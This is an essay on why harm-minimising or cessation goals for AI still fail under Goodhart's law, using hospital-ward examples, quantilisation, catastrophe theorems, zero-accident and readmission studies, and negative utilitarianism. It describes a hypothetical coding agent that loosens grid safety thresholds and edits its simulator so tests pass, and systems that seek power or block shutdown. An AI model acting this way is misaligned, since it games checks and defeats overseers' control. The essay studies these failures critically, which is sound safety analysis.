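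Neth's alternatives compare states directly. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best attainable state has at least one unlisted feature above its minimum. An optimiser that drives all unlisted features to their minimums then can't reach a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some unlisted feature is above its minimum today and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Driving the unlisted features to their minimums must then leave things worse than they began. The start at (3, 3) meets this condition and the start at (2, 2) doesn't, since 4.25 is less than 6 but more than 4.

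Actual Balance seems the more useful test for a ward. A system that targets only pain can do a lot of damage where patients are mostly awake, fed and able to see their families. It might still be a net benefit in a field hospital that has run out of anaesthetic. Neither condition determines how soon the decline begins, because the theorem describes only the end state.

### When harm reaches zero

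The proof requires that the objective improve whenever a listed feature increases, which may not hold for a measure of harm. For example, once nobody is in pain, more pain relief can't lower the pain score. Neither paper works through this case, so what follows extends their argument.

In Neth's example, let x now stand for pain relief and y for everything else the staff do for patients. Suppose the pain is gone once x reaches 3, so H is 3 − x below that point and zero from there on. A system that starts from (2, 2) raises x to 3. Taking resources from y to raise x further would not lower H, so the system gains nothing from the exchange the proof relies on, and y can stay at 2 indefinitely.

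How much this helps depends on how much else must be given up to remove the last of the harm. If the pain is gone only when x reaches 4.1, a system starting from (3, 3) has to cut y to 1.5, and patients lose half of everything else. If it takes an x of more than 4.25, the resources run out before the pain is gone, and y goes to zero, as in the theorem.

A floor removes the reason for lowering y but gives no reason to leave it alone. Once H is zero, a state in which y is zero scores the same as one in which y is 3.5. A doctor can complete the goal of ending the pain in bed 1 with either a nerve block or a general anaesthetic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that if a robot holds every unlisted feature constant, any gain in its objective is a real gain. But that requires protecting a large and partly unknown set of features, which the objective was too short to include.

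### Being sure that harm has ended

So far we have assumed that the system knows when H is zero. On a real ward it has only evidence, such as a reported score of 0, a relaxed face and a slow pulse. (The evidence may also be misleading, which is a separate problem of measurement.) Suppose an expected-utility maximiser has a cessation goal worth 1 if the pain has ended and 0 if it hasn't. Its expected utility is then the probability that the pain has ended. However high that probability is, more treatment and more checking can usually raise it.

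The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument about finite goals in general in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises a version in which an agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. It can recount them, build better counting instruments, and then look for faults in its own memory of the result. Bostrom uses the term *infrastructure profusion* for this outcome, in which the agent harms people by turning most of the available resources into equipment for its goal.

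The numbers from Neth's example show how this can undo the benefit of a floor. Let x now be the resources the system spends on treating the pain and checking that it has gone, and suppose each unit cuts the remaining doubt by a factor of ten. The probability that the pain has ended is then 1 − 10⁻ˣ.

| Treating and checking (x) | Probability that the pain has ended | Most that remains for everything else (y) |
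|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 99% | 4.00 |
| 3.00 | 99.9% | 3.58 |
| 4.00 | 99.99% | 2.00 |
| 4.25 | 99.994% | 0.00 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.9 of a percentage point, and going to 99.99% gains another 0.09. The final step gains less than 0.005. Each gain is still above zero and y isn't part of the objective, so the system takes every step and finishes exactly where the happiness optimiser did. The probability always rises with x, as the theorem requires, because no finite x can remove all doubt about whether pain is zero, even though a finite x can bring pain itself to zero.

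Nurses stop checking long before this because they have other things to do. The managers could similarly limit the system's checking by charging it for the resources it uses. Suppose they value ending the pain at £10,000 and each tenfold cut in doubt costs £50. Going from 99% to 99.9% certainty is worth £90, so the system does it, but it stops there because going to 99.99% is worth only £9.

But the penalty has to cover everything the system might use up or damage, and a list of penalties can have the same gaps as a list of goals. If it covers only staff hours and drugs, a nurse on a quiet shift could still wake a patient every ten minutes to ask whether she is in pain, because lost sleep isn't penalised.

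A deadline may work better. If the goal is for the patient in bed 1 to be free of pain at six o'clock, then after six the system can no longer correct a failure, so it gains nothing from further checking. According to the reading-group guide, short time horizons also make long-term investment in infrastructure less worthwhile. Until six, though, the system still has every reason to make success as certain as it can, and a very capable system could do a lot in that time.

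### Settling for good enough

One reader of the guide objected that sensible minds don't work like Bostrom's agent. People *satisfice*, to use the economist Herbert Simon's term, which means they take an option that is good enough and move on to the next problem. A ward system that accepted any plan with a 99% chance of ending the pain could stop at the first row of the table.

Every plan above the threshold is equally acceptable to a satisficer, so, like a system that obeys only prohibitions, it needs something else to choose among the plans that remain. One way to clear almost any threshold is to build a maximiser and give it the task, and a satisficer could settle on that plan.

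Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more specific rule for choosing among good plans, called *quantilisation*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The system starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as treatment plans weighted by how likely competent doctors are to draw them up. It ranks these by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative weights. With q = 1, the system imitates the doctors. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser limited to actions a doctor might conceivably take.

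Discarding the lower part of the ranking multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q. Let γ(a) be the ordinary probability of action *a*, let Q(a) be its probability under quantilisation, and let c(a) be any harm it does that the objective fails to count. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

The expected uncounted harm is at most 1/q times what ordinary behavior would cause, so at most 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. This bound is useful because it holds even if nobody knows what c is. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 would do grave damage that the pain score doesn't measure, a system with q = 0.1 chooses such a plan in at most 1 in 1,000 decisions on average, whereas a maximiser might choose one every time.

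The faulty scorer from the best-of-n example, which ranks the rare bad answers first, makes a good test. Quantilising with it would give these results:

| Fraction kept (q) | Share of bad answers | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.800 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.400 |

The share of bad answers rises exactly as fast as the limit allows. Keeping the top half beats the best result in the earlier table (0.844, with four draws), but keeping the top 2% is much worse than not optimising at all. *Embedded Agency* objects that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly all at once. It also asks where a trustworthy distribution of ordinary actions would come from, and notes that a quantiliser has no special reason to make its successors quantilise.

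A quantiliser's random choice from the top of its ranking offers little safety unless the distribution it draws from favours ordinary actions. MIRI argues that a quantiliser will rarely delegate to a maximiser if delegating is very unlikely under its distribution, as it presumably would be under one based on doctors' plans. But *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilisers whose distribution gives every available option the same weight, and includes them among the decision rules that tend to seek power.

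Taylor also found that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the limit applies to each decision separately. If a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, each fairly ordinary, a system with q = 0.1 could make the sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

Training a quantiliser is also an open problem, according to a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. The reply suggests instead giving AI systems diminishing marginal utility, so that each further gain is worth less than the one before. This should make a system less willing to gamble on enormous gains. It wouldn't by itself end the search for certainty, because each further gain would still be worth something.

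Another approach is to tell the agent about the problem. *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent whose only knowledge of the true goal is that fully maximising the proxy would serve it worse than some default policy. This knowledge changes what the agent chooses. A commenter replied that the knowledge rules out very little, and that the agent would find a different extreme plan.

People could also stop the optimisation themselves. Neth considers letting a system optimise until things start to get worse, then switching it off and looking for a better proxy. This is probably the most practical of the remedies, and hospitals already do something similar when they withdraw a failing target. However, people have to notice the damage in time, which is difficult if it is delayed or affects something they don't measure. The system must also not prevent them from switching it off.

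None of these remedies depends on the goal being negatively stated. A quantiliser whose goal is for patients to thrive has the same limit on unmeasured harm as one whose goal is for patients not to be in pain.

### How much an objective would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, makes a broader argument that doesn't involve trading features against each other. Its example happens to use a largely negative goal. A coding agent maintains the software that runs an energy grid, and its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic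 blackout.

Outages are about as easy to recognise as any harm, and their count cannot fall below zero. Neither fact helps here, because the agent lowers the count by removing the protection that small outages provide. The designers could forbid changes to the thresholds once they had thought of this method. The three researchers accept that designers can usually patch any particular failure, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

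In the formal model, each policy produces outcomes with certain probabilities, and the designers' true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent understands its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected score on a proxy. The proxy can be almost any function of outcomes, so "minus the number of people in pain" and "the number of people thriving" both qualify. It only needs to have a top-ranked outcome, a next-ranked one and so on, with ties allowed. A harm measure that can't go below zero meets this requirement, with all the zero-harm outcomes tied for first place. The rule for breaking ties is unrelated to what the designers want.

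The model defines catastrophe by reference to two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts without knowing anything about the world will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. Call the value of the best such behavior V₀. A highly capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal will rearrange the world into something nobody wanted. Call the average value of that V̄, which the researchers expect to be near zero, and let σ be its standard deviation. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between these two cases. To reach the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

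(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ/2)

bits of information about the true reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins that land heads with the probabilities shown, and it reflects how much information it takes to pick out an acceptable outcome. The quantity p is the greatest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome if it tries. Because a given acceptable outcome may be out of reach, the designers have to identify roughly 1/p of them as alternatives.

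For the coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and the designers might need millions or billions of them. The requirement is much smaller under less extreme assumptions. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The theorem is alarming only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare or each particular outcome is extraordinarily hard to bring about. Both may well be true when an outcome is an entire future record.

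The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extension lets designers generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and the researchers argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive. People who favor negative goals could reply that, if harm is easier to recognise than good, the three words "people in agony" may identify a vast and varied set of bad outcomes, and neither version of the theorem allows for knowledge that applies to so many different outcomes. But the agent would be safe only if most outcomes *without* agony were also acceptable, or if the designers had some way of choosing among them.

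The theorem covers only objectives that score outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a rule about the agent's own actions, such as "never change a shutdown threshold".

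## How each form of Goodhart's law affects a measure of harm

Minimising and cessation goals need a measure of harm, unlike a rule such as "never change a shutdown threshold". In Neth's example, the damage came from what the goal left out. A goal can also fail on the harm it names if the measure the system uses stops tracking that harm. All four variants of Goodhart's law can cause this, and a floor at zero helps less than one might expect.

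### Low readings and lucky errors

Say the ward replaces its 0-to-10 question with a scale from 0 to 100. True pain is normally distributed across the patients, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Each reading is the patient's true pain plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10.

A patient gives a reading of 20. Half of the variation in readings comes from pain and half from error, so half of the 30-point gap between this reading and the average is probably error:

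expected pain = 50 + [100 / (100 + 100)] × (20 − 50) = 35

The chance that this patient's true pain is 20 or lower is under 2%.

This is regressional Goodhart in mirror image, with selection favouring cases where the measure understates the harm. If the ward system sends home the patients with the lowest readings, they will on average be in more pain than it thinks. The problem is fairly mild, since each point off the reading still means half a point less pain. Averaging four readings per patient would help too. An average of 20 would then imply an expected pain of 26, provided the four errors are independent. (They won't be if a stoical patient understates the pain every time.)

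True pain cannot be below zero, so any error in a reading of 0 must be an understatement. The formula gives an expected pain of 25 for a patient with that reading. Someone pursuing a cessation goal who stops when the reading reaches 0 will therefore tend to stop too early.

### Total sedation

Extremal Goodhart does more damage. Here are some invented figures for one patient on different doses of a sedative, with welfare also on a scale from 0 to 100:

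| Dose | Pain score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 |
| Low | 50 | 50 |
| Moderate | 30 | 70 |
| High | 15 | 60 |
| Total sedation | 0 | 10 |

Up to the moderate dose, each one-point drop in the pain score raises welfare by one point. Extrapolating from those three rows gives a predicted welfare of 100 at a score of zero. But a patient nobody can wake can't eat, walk, talk to her family or tell a nurse that something is wrong.

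A floor limits this kind of failure. Once a pain score reaches zero, a system minimizing it has no reason to move further from familiar conditions, as it might with a measure that has no upper limit. On a ward full of sick people, though, a score of zero may already be well outside the ordinary range.

Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, suggests using a metric to set a standard instead of as a value to maximise, which can reduce the pressure towards extremes. A system told to "keep every score at 30 or below" would satisfice. It could stop at the moderate dose, because total sedation would meet the standard no better. However, someone has to choose the 30, which requires knowing roughly where the ordinary range ends, and a target of zero has the advantage of avoiding that choice. Manheim also recommends combining several metrics. For instance, counting the hours a patient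 spends awake would expose total sedation.

### Removing the symptom

Ten patients on the ward have infected wounds, and the staff know this because all ten have a fever. The managers tell the system to bring the number of fevers to zero. Antibiotics would clear eight of the infections and their fevers within a few days. A drug that only lowers body temperature would end all ten fevers by the evening but leave all ten infections. The system orders the second drug because it would leave no fevers, while antibiotics would leave two.

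Fever had been a perfect guide to infection until then. It stopped being one because the system acted on the fever, which is an effect of the infection, and left the infection itself unchanged. This is causal Goodhart. It does further harm here because the nurses would have used the fevers to find the patients who needed treatment. The software agent that loosened the shutdown thresholds on the energy grid made the same kind of mistake.

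People often recognise harm by a signal such as pain, a fever, an alarm or a complaint. This is a large part of why harm seems easier to measure than flourishing. But the signal is separate from the harm and is often easier to remove.

### Fewer reports, more harm

In the adversarial case, other people have a reason to remove the signal. Suppose 100 patients a year are injured on the ward by falls, wrong doses and so on, and staff report 80% of these injuries. The hospital then starts to fine the ward for every report. Staff now report only 10% of injuries, and because they no longer discuss what went wrong, injuries rise to 150 a year.

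| | Before the fines | After the fines |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 100 | 150 |
| Share reported | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Reports | 80 | 15 |
| Unreported injuries | 20 | 135 |

Reports have fallen by 81% while injuries have risen by 50%. With 10% of injuries reported, injuries would have to reach 800 a year before the number of reports returned to its old level.

The fines also reward prevention less as concealment spreads. When staff report 80% of injuries, preventing one injury removes 0.8 of a report on average, almost as much as the one report removed by persuading a colleague not to file. When they report only 10%, the ward has to prevent ten injuries, on average, to remove one report.

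A negative measure makes cheating easy, because an unreported injury leaves the same record as no injury. A ward that exaggerated its number of cured patients, by contrast, would have to invent some, and an inspector could check whether they existed.

The University of Delaware's *Why Zero Injuries is a Bad Safety Goal* cites a 2012 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that rewarding workers for low rates of reported injury may discourage them from reporting injuries. The federal workplace safety agency used to advise employers against such rewards, even ones as small as free pizza on Fridays. Similarly, when developers penalise the misbehaviour they detect in AI systems, they can reduce detection more than they reduce misbehaviour.

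Manheim suggests keeping some metrics secret, or choosing them only after people have acted, so that nobody knows what to game. Staff may think this unfair, and it lets managers pick whichever metric suits them. On a ward, it may be simpler to have someone from outside examine a few patients.

### Why rare, large errors matter so much

Regressional Goodhart was mild in the first example because very large errors were unlikely. A reading 30 points below average is over nine times as likely to come from pain 15 points below average and a 15-point error as from average pain and a 30-point error.

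In a variant of this example, one patient in every 1,000, whatever their pain, is asleep when the nurse checks, and the nurse enters a 0. The system again selects the patients with the lowest readings.

| Readings selected | Average true pain, normal errors only | Average true pain, with false zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or below | 36.8 | 37.0 |
| 20 or below | 32.5 | 33.4 |
| 10 or below | 27.9 | 34.5 |
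| 0 | 23.2 | 45.5 |

(The normal distribution allows readings below zero, which the nurse would enter as 0.) The false zeros have little effect while the cut-off is high. Below a cut-off of 20 they start to dominate, and at a reading of 0 they account for five out of every six patients. Those patients are in nearly as much pain as everyone else on the ward, so the tighter standard produces a worse result.

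*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, covers several combinations of goal and error besides the power-law case described earlier. It examines whether the measure M still correlates with the true goal G among the options with the highest M, as that group shrinks. (Higher is better here, so on the ward G would be freedom from pain, and an error that makes things look better than they are would be positive.) Under *weak* Goodhart, the correlation falls to zero and further optimisation is useless. Under *strong* Goodhart, it becomes negative and further optimisation does harm.

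Which one occurs depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Under a normal distribution they become rare extremely fast. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error always divides its frequency by roughly the same number, so enormous errors remain possible. The main cases are:

| Goal | Error | What happens as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
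| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, and the correlation fades very slowly |
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal rises and then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average for unselected options |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail | The measure becomes an almost perfect guide |
| Power law | Power law, thicker tail | The measure and the goal become negatively correlated |

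An option can score very high because it is very good or because the error in its score is very large, and hard selection finds more of whichever is more common at the extremes. This can make a measure useless, and the measure can also do harm when errors follow a power law, because an error that must be at least a certain size will then exceed that size, on average, by an amount proportional to it. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to get into the top group, so once there its score tends to exceed the cutoff by more. The highest scores in the group therefore go disproportionately to the worst options.

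A high correlation with the goal in ordinary conditions offers little protection when a measure's errors are thick-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with such errors, a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.9 may become counterproductive once someone selects fewer than about half of the options. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, they approximate the limit at a correlation of 0.99 as about the top one in 50 billion.

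They also simulated 100,000 versions of a simple content recommendation algorithm. The measure understated users' susceptibility to addiction but still had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure had a true score of 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539.

### When errors depend on the harm

Most of those results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. They also redefine the forms of Goodhart's law by what happens to the goal. Under *benign* Goodhart, the measure stops being informative but the goal still approaches its maximum. Under *weak* Goodhart, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and under *strong* Goodhart it falls to its minimum.

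Under the new definitions, a normally distributed goal with normally distributed errors is benign instead of very weak Goodhart. A bounded goal with power-law errors is weak instead of strong, because the goal falls back only to its average.

If both distributions are normal and the goal varies more than the error, Goodhart's law remains benign however the two are related, and only the discount changes. If the ward's errors had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, a one-point drop in the reading would imply a 0.8-point drop in pain with error and pain independent, a 0.71-point drop with a correlation of 0.5, and a full one-point drop with a correlation of −0.5.

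When heavy-tailed errors mostly belong to bad options, tighter selection can drive the expected goal down to zero, its minimum, as Majka and El-Mhamdi show with an example. The goal falls faster when the tail of the error is thinner, because then only even worse options can produce errors of the necessary size. Doubling the required score can cut the expected goal to a quarter, or to an eighth with a thinner tail. Judging a measure therefore requires knowing which options the large errors belong to, as well as how thick the tail is.

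A floor at zero is unhelpful here because the largest understatements can occur only in the worst cases. A measure that can't go below zero can understate a patient's pain by at most the amount of that pain, so it can be 5 points too low for someone whose true pain is 5, and 90 points too low for someone whose true pain is 90.

A theorem in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows how bad this kind of dependence can be. In the theorem, the goal can't rise above zero, and the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. But the error's tail is slightly thicker where the goal is lower, and the expected goal falls without limit as selection tightens. If the goal is minus the amount of harm, then harm can't fall below zero, and expected harm still grows without limit as we select more strongly for the options that look least harmful.

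The theorem doesn't transfer exactly, because its measure can rise without limit, while a measure of harm with a floor stops at zero, and selection stops there too. If measured harm starts at 80, the apparent improvement can't exceed 80. The hidden harm is the true harm, H, minus the measured harm, *m*, and it can be as large as H. In the reporting example, 135 injuries were hidden when the apparent improvement was 65, and all 150 would have been hidden if reports had reached zero.

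When many plans score zero on a measure of harm, the expected harm from choosing one depends on how many of them are actually harmless. If 95 in every 100 are harmless and the other five each conceal 100 injuries, a random choice causes five injuries on average. A system that picks the cheapest of these plans could cause many more, because hiding an injury often costs less than preventing one.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know in advance which kind of Goodhart's law will apply, because finding out would require a formal statement of the true goal. It calls the strong kind a plausible default for general-purpose AI and calls for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. The argument is more persuasive for something as broad as human preferences than for pain on a ward, where people can check some of the errors directly if they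 choose the right patients. Checking 100 random patients would miss the false zeros about 90% of the time, while checking ten patients with readings of 0 would almost certainly find some.

### "Zero accidents" on building sites

Many large British construction firms have made "zero accidents" a goal. In *UK construction safety*, Sherratt and Dainty (2017) compared firms with and without such policies, using four years of accident data from the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator. The risk of death or a life-changing injury appeared slightly higher under the zero policies. They call this a possible "zero paradox" but advise treating the finding with caution.

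The figures bear that out. Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a critique by a firm of accident investigators, gives the following numbers for the study, which covered 20 of the largest contractors:

| | Zero policy | No zero policy |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 9 | 11 |
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

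With this many casualties, the 95% confidence interval for a ratio of 7 to 6 runs from roughly 0.94 to 1.45, even if every casualty was an independent event, so chance could easily account for the difference. Turnover is also a crude substitute for hours worked, and firms that do more dangerous work may be more likely to adopt a zero policy.

Neucom, which supports a well-defined zero commitment, objects mainly to how the study sorted the firms. Sherratt and Dainty classified them by their websites, which don't show what happens on site. Neucom believes that three of the four deaths occurred at Laing O'Rourke. That contractor's board had signed up to a zero policy, but the firm may not have carried it out on many sites. Moving it would leave one death in the zero group and put three in the other. The study didn't name its firms, so Neucom's identification of Laing O'Rourke is an inference.

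The evidence in favour of zero policies isn't strong either. According to *Moving toward a Zero Injury Objective*, many construction firms committed to zero had considerably better safety records than the industry as a whole. But those firms chose the policy themselves, and under-reporting could also produce a better record. The British study counted deaths and major injuries, which are harder to hide than sprains, so it is a better test of whether zero policies protect people, though it can't show whether they suppress reports of minor injuries.

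A firm could also reduce its injury count honestly and still fail to prevent deaths. Safety managers long assumed that minor and serious injuries had the same causes and occurred in a fixed ratio, so fewer cuts and sprains should have meant fewer deaths. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* reports very strong evidence that the ratio isn't fixed, which has led researchers to suspect that serious injuries have different causes. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues note in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* that people increasingly define safety as the capacity to control critical hazards, which is a positive goal, instead of as the absence of harm.

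Defenders of the policy reply that critics have misunderstood it. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017), in *Vision Zero*, describe it as a process rather than a target, based on the assumption that all accidents are preventable. Sherratt and Dainty, in *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, ask why zero shouldn't be the target if all accidents are preventable, and why the name includes zero if it isn't the target. Before anyone recommends such policies, they want evidence that the policies don't discourage reporting or learning.

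One success story that Sherratt and Dainty discuss is a 2014 case study of injury reduction at New Zealand Aluminium Smelters, a company that did aim for zero injuries. They attribute its success to persistence with the "hierarchy of control", a long-established ranking of safety measures that starts with removing the hazard and ends with protective equipment. Removing a dangerous machine reduces both injuries and reports of them, so a firm that works this way has little to gain from hiding injuries.

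### Penalties for readmitting patients

American hospitals provide a larger test of a negative target. In 2010 the US government announced the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which would penalise hospitals where unusually many patients came back within 30 days of discharge. The program at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Penalties began in October 2012 at up to 1% of a hospital's payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, and the maximum later rose to 3%, according to *Impact of pay-for-performance on hospital readmissions in Lebanon*.

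Readmissions fell, but a hospital can reduce them by turning away people who need a bed, and some of those people might die. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) looked for such deaths in about 9 million hospital stays by Medicare patients from 2006 to 2014.

| | Readmitted within 30 days, 2006 | 2014 | Died within 30 days of discharge, 2006 | 2014 |
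|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 18.9% | 16.0% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Heart failure | 23.0% | 21.4% | 7.4% | 9.2% |
| Pneumonia | 17.4% | 16.5% | 7.6% | 8.6% |

Deaths after heart failure rose, but patients admitted with the condition were also getting sicker. After adjustment for this, the monthly trends add up to a rise of about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 before adjustment. Some deaths also seem to have moved from the hospital to the weeks after discharge. For pneumonia, the share of patients who died either in hospital or within 30 days of discharge stayed at about 13.2%.

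Khera and colleagues then tested whether the adjusted trends in deaths after discharge changed direction when the government announced the programme or when the penalties began. They found no significant change for any of the three conditions. Deaths after discharge for heart failure had been rising since 2007, three years before the announcement.

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) reached a different conclusion in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, which analysed more than 8 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. They found that the programme was associated with more deaths after discharge among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks. They left open whether the programme caused the increase. NEJM Journal Watch puts the increase after the programme was announced at 0.22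 percentage points.

The two results are closer than they sound. For heart failure, the first study estimated that deaths rose faster after the announcement, by an extra 0.006 points a month (confidence interval −0.002 to 0.015). The upper end would add 0.45 points over the 30 months before the penalties started. So that study found no clear evidence of harm, but it couldn't rule out harm as large as the other study reported. National trends are weak evidence on this question because so much else was changing at the same time.

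*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) used a better comparison, between hospitals that had a much stronger incentive under the rules to cut readmissions and others over the same years. Hospitals' responses to the penalty explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions and also reduced deaths from heart attacks. About half of the fall in readmissions came from better care, and the rest came from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. A working-paper version reports a 5% decrease in readmissions and a 3% decrease in deaths within 30 days.

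The readmission measure has other faults. *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* (Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman, 2026) examined 3,203 hospitals and found that the penalties partly reflect which patients join private Medicare plans. Correcting for this would move at least $284 million a year in penalties between hospitals. *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies* notes that more patients have been returning to a different hospital from the one that discharged them, and suggests that hospitals may be discouraging people from coming back. The penalty counts readmissions to any hospital, so a hospital can't avoid it by sending a patient elsewhere, but could by persuading the patient to stay at home.

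Even so, the target worked for heart attacks, where both readmissions and deaths fell. Hospitals could prevent readmissions through better treatment, and Medicare could count readmissions from hospitals' bills, so a hospital that hid one would have lost the payment for it. Researchers could also compare the results with deaths, which the penalty didn't target and hospitals could hardly conceal. Hospitals could still be more selective about whom they readmitted, because a patient they turned away never appeared in the bills as a readmission.

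## Reducing harm by removing those who could be harmed

A hospital that turns away a returning patient lowers its readmission rate without making anyone healthier. Any measure that adds up harm across a group of people has the same weakness if the decision-maker can change who is in the group. Let N be the set of people who exist and hᵢ the harm that person *i* suffers, which can't be below zero. Total harm is

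H = Σ hᵢ, over every *i* in N

If N is empty, the sum has no terms and H is zero, its lowest possible value. An empty world is therefore a *degenerate minimum*, a solution that minimizes a harm measure while defeating its purpose.

Take the ward with one free doctor, where the patient in bed 1 has a pain score of 8 and four others have a 3 each. The system could now also change who is on the ward:

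| Action | Patients | Total pain | Average pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Give the patient in bed 1 a nerve block | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Send the patient in bed 1 home untreated | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Treat the four milder cases | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Admit five people with a score of 1 each | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Send everyone home | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Sending home a patient with a broken hip lowers the ward's total pain by as much as treating her does. The average falls further if she is treated, because she still counts as one of the five patients, but it also falls if she goes home untreated, as it does whenever someone with above-average pain leaves. If the five pain scores were 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1, the system could lower the average from 4 to 1 by removing the worst-off patient four times in a row. It could also lower the average by admitting people with mild headaches, even though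 this would add to the ward's total pain.

A measure that covered the whole town would expose this trick, because the patient still has a broken hip at home. But once a measure covers everyone, the only ways left to shrink the group are to kill people or prevent births. A standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, quoted in MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, describes a system designed to minimise human suffering over time. People would find ways to suffer even in paradise, so the system's best decision is to end the human race as soon as possible, since "no humans, no suffering".

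### The benevolent world-exploder

Philosophers had already made this objection to a moral theory. *Negative utilitarianism* is the family of views that give reducing suffering priority over, or sole importance compared with, increasing happiness. The name comes from R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page reply to Karl Popper, who had written that ethics becomes clearer if we demand the elimination of suffering instead of the promotion of happiness. Smart's argument runs as follows:

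1. The right act is whichever one leads to the least suffering.
2. A ruler has a weapon that would kill every human being instantly and painlessly.
3. If the ruler doesn't use it, people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die.
4. Using the weapon therefore leads to less suffering than not using it, and the ruler has a duty to use it.
5. But using it would be wicked.
6. The first premise is therefore false.

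A single future toothache is enough to satisfy the third premise, however happy everyone would otherwise have been. Smart thought the same reasoning would justify murdering individuals, since the illness ahead of most people far outweighs the brief pain of a stabbing, and that the state could license murders if unregulated murder made society chaotic.

(Smart wasn't quite the first. Simon Knutsson (2017), in a paper on the argument, traces it to Ingemar Hedenius, who published it in Swedish in 1955 as a problem for his own theory.)

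Popper had proposed two other principles alongside reducing suffering: tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. A ruler who blows up humanity presumably violates both. Smart replied that tyranny is wrong mainly because it leads to misery in the long run, and the explosion would leave no long run in which misery could follow. He also thought that anyone who took negative utilitarianism seriously would let it override the other two principles. Smart's argument works only if the ruler may trade off "no tyranny" against reducing suffering. If "no tyranny" is instead a prohibition, it rules out using the weapon before the ruler weighs any suffering.

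It is unclear how far Popper held the view that Smart attacked. Toby Ord writes in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) that Popper later accepted that the conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were the test of right action, but said he had meant it only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering disputes this in its *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, pointing out that Popper described fighting suffering as a duty and never restricted it to governments. In a later chapter also titled *Negative utilitarianism*, Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, thought that a charitable reader shouldn't attribute the theory to Popper.

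### Which versions the objection reaches

Ord distinguishes four versions by how much happiness counts. A fifth replaces suffering with frustrated preferences.

| Version | What counts | When destroying the world scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering | If any suffering lies ahead |
| Lexical | Suffering first, with happiness only breaking ties | If any suffering lies ahead |
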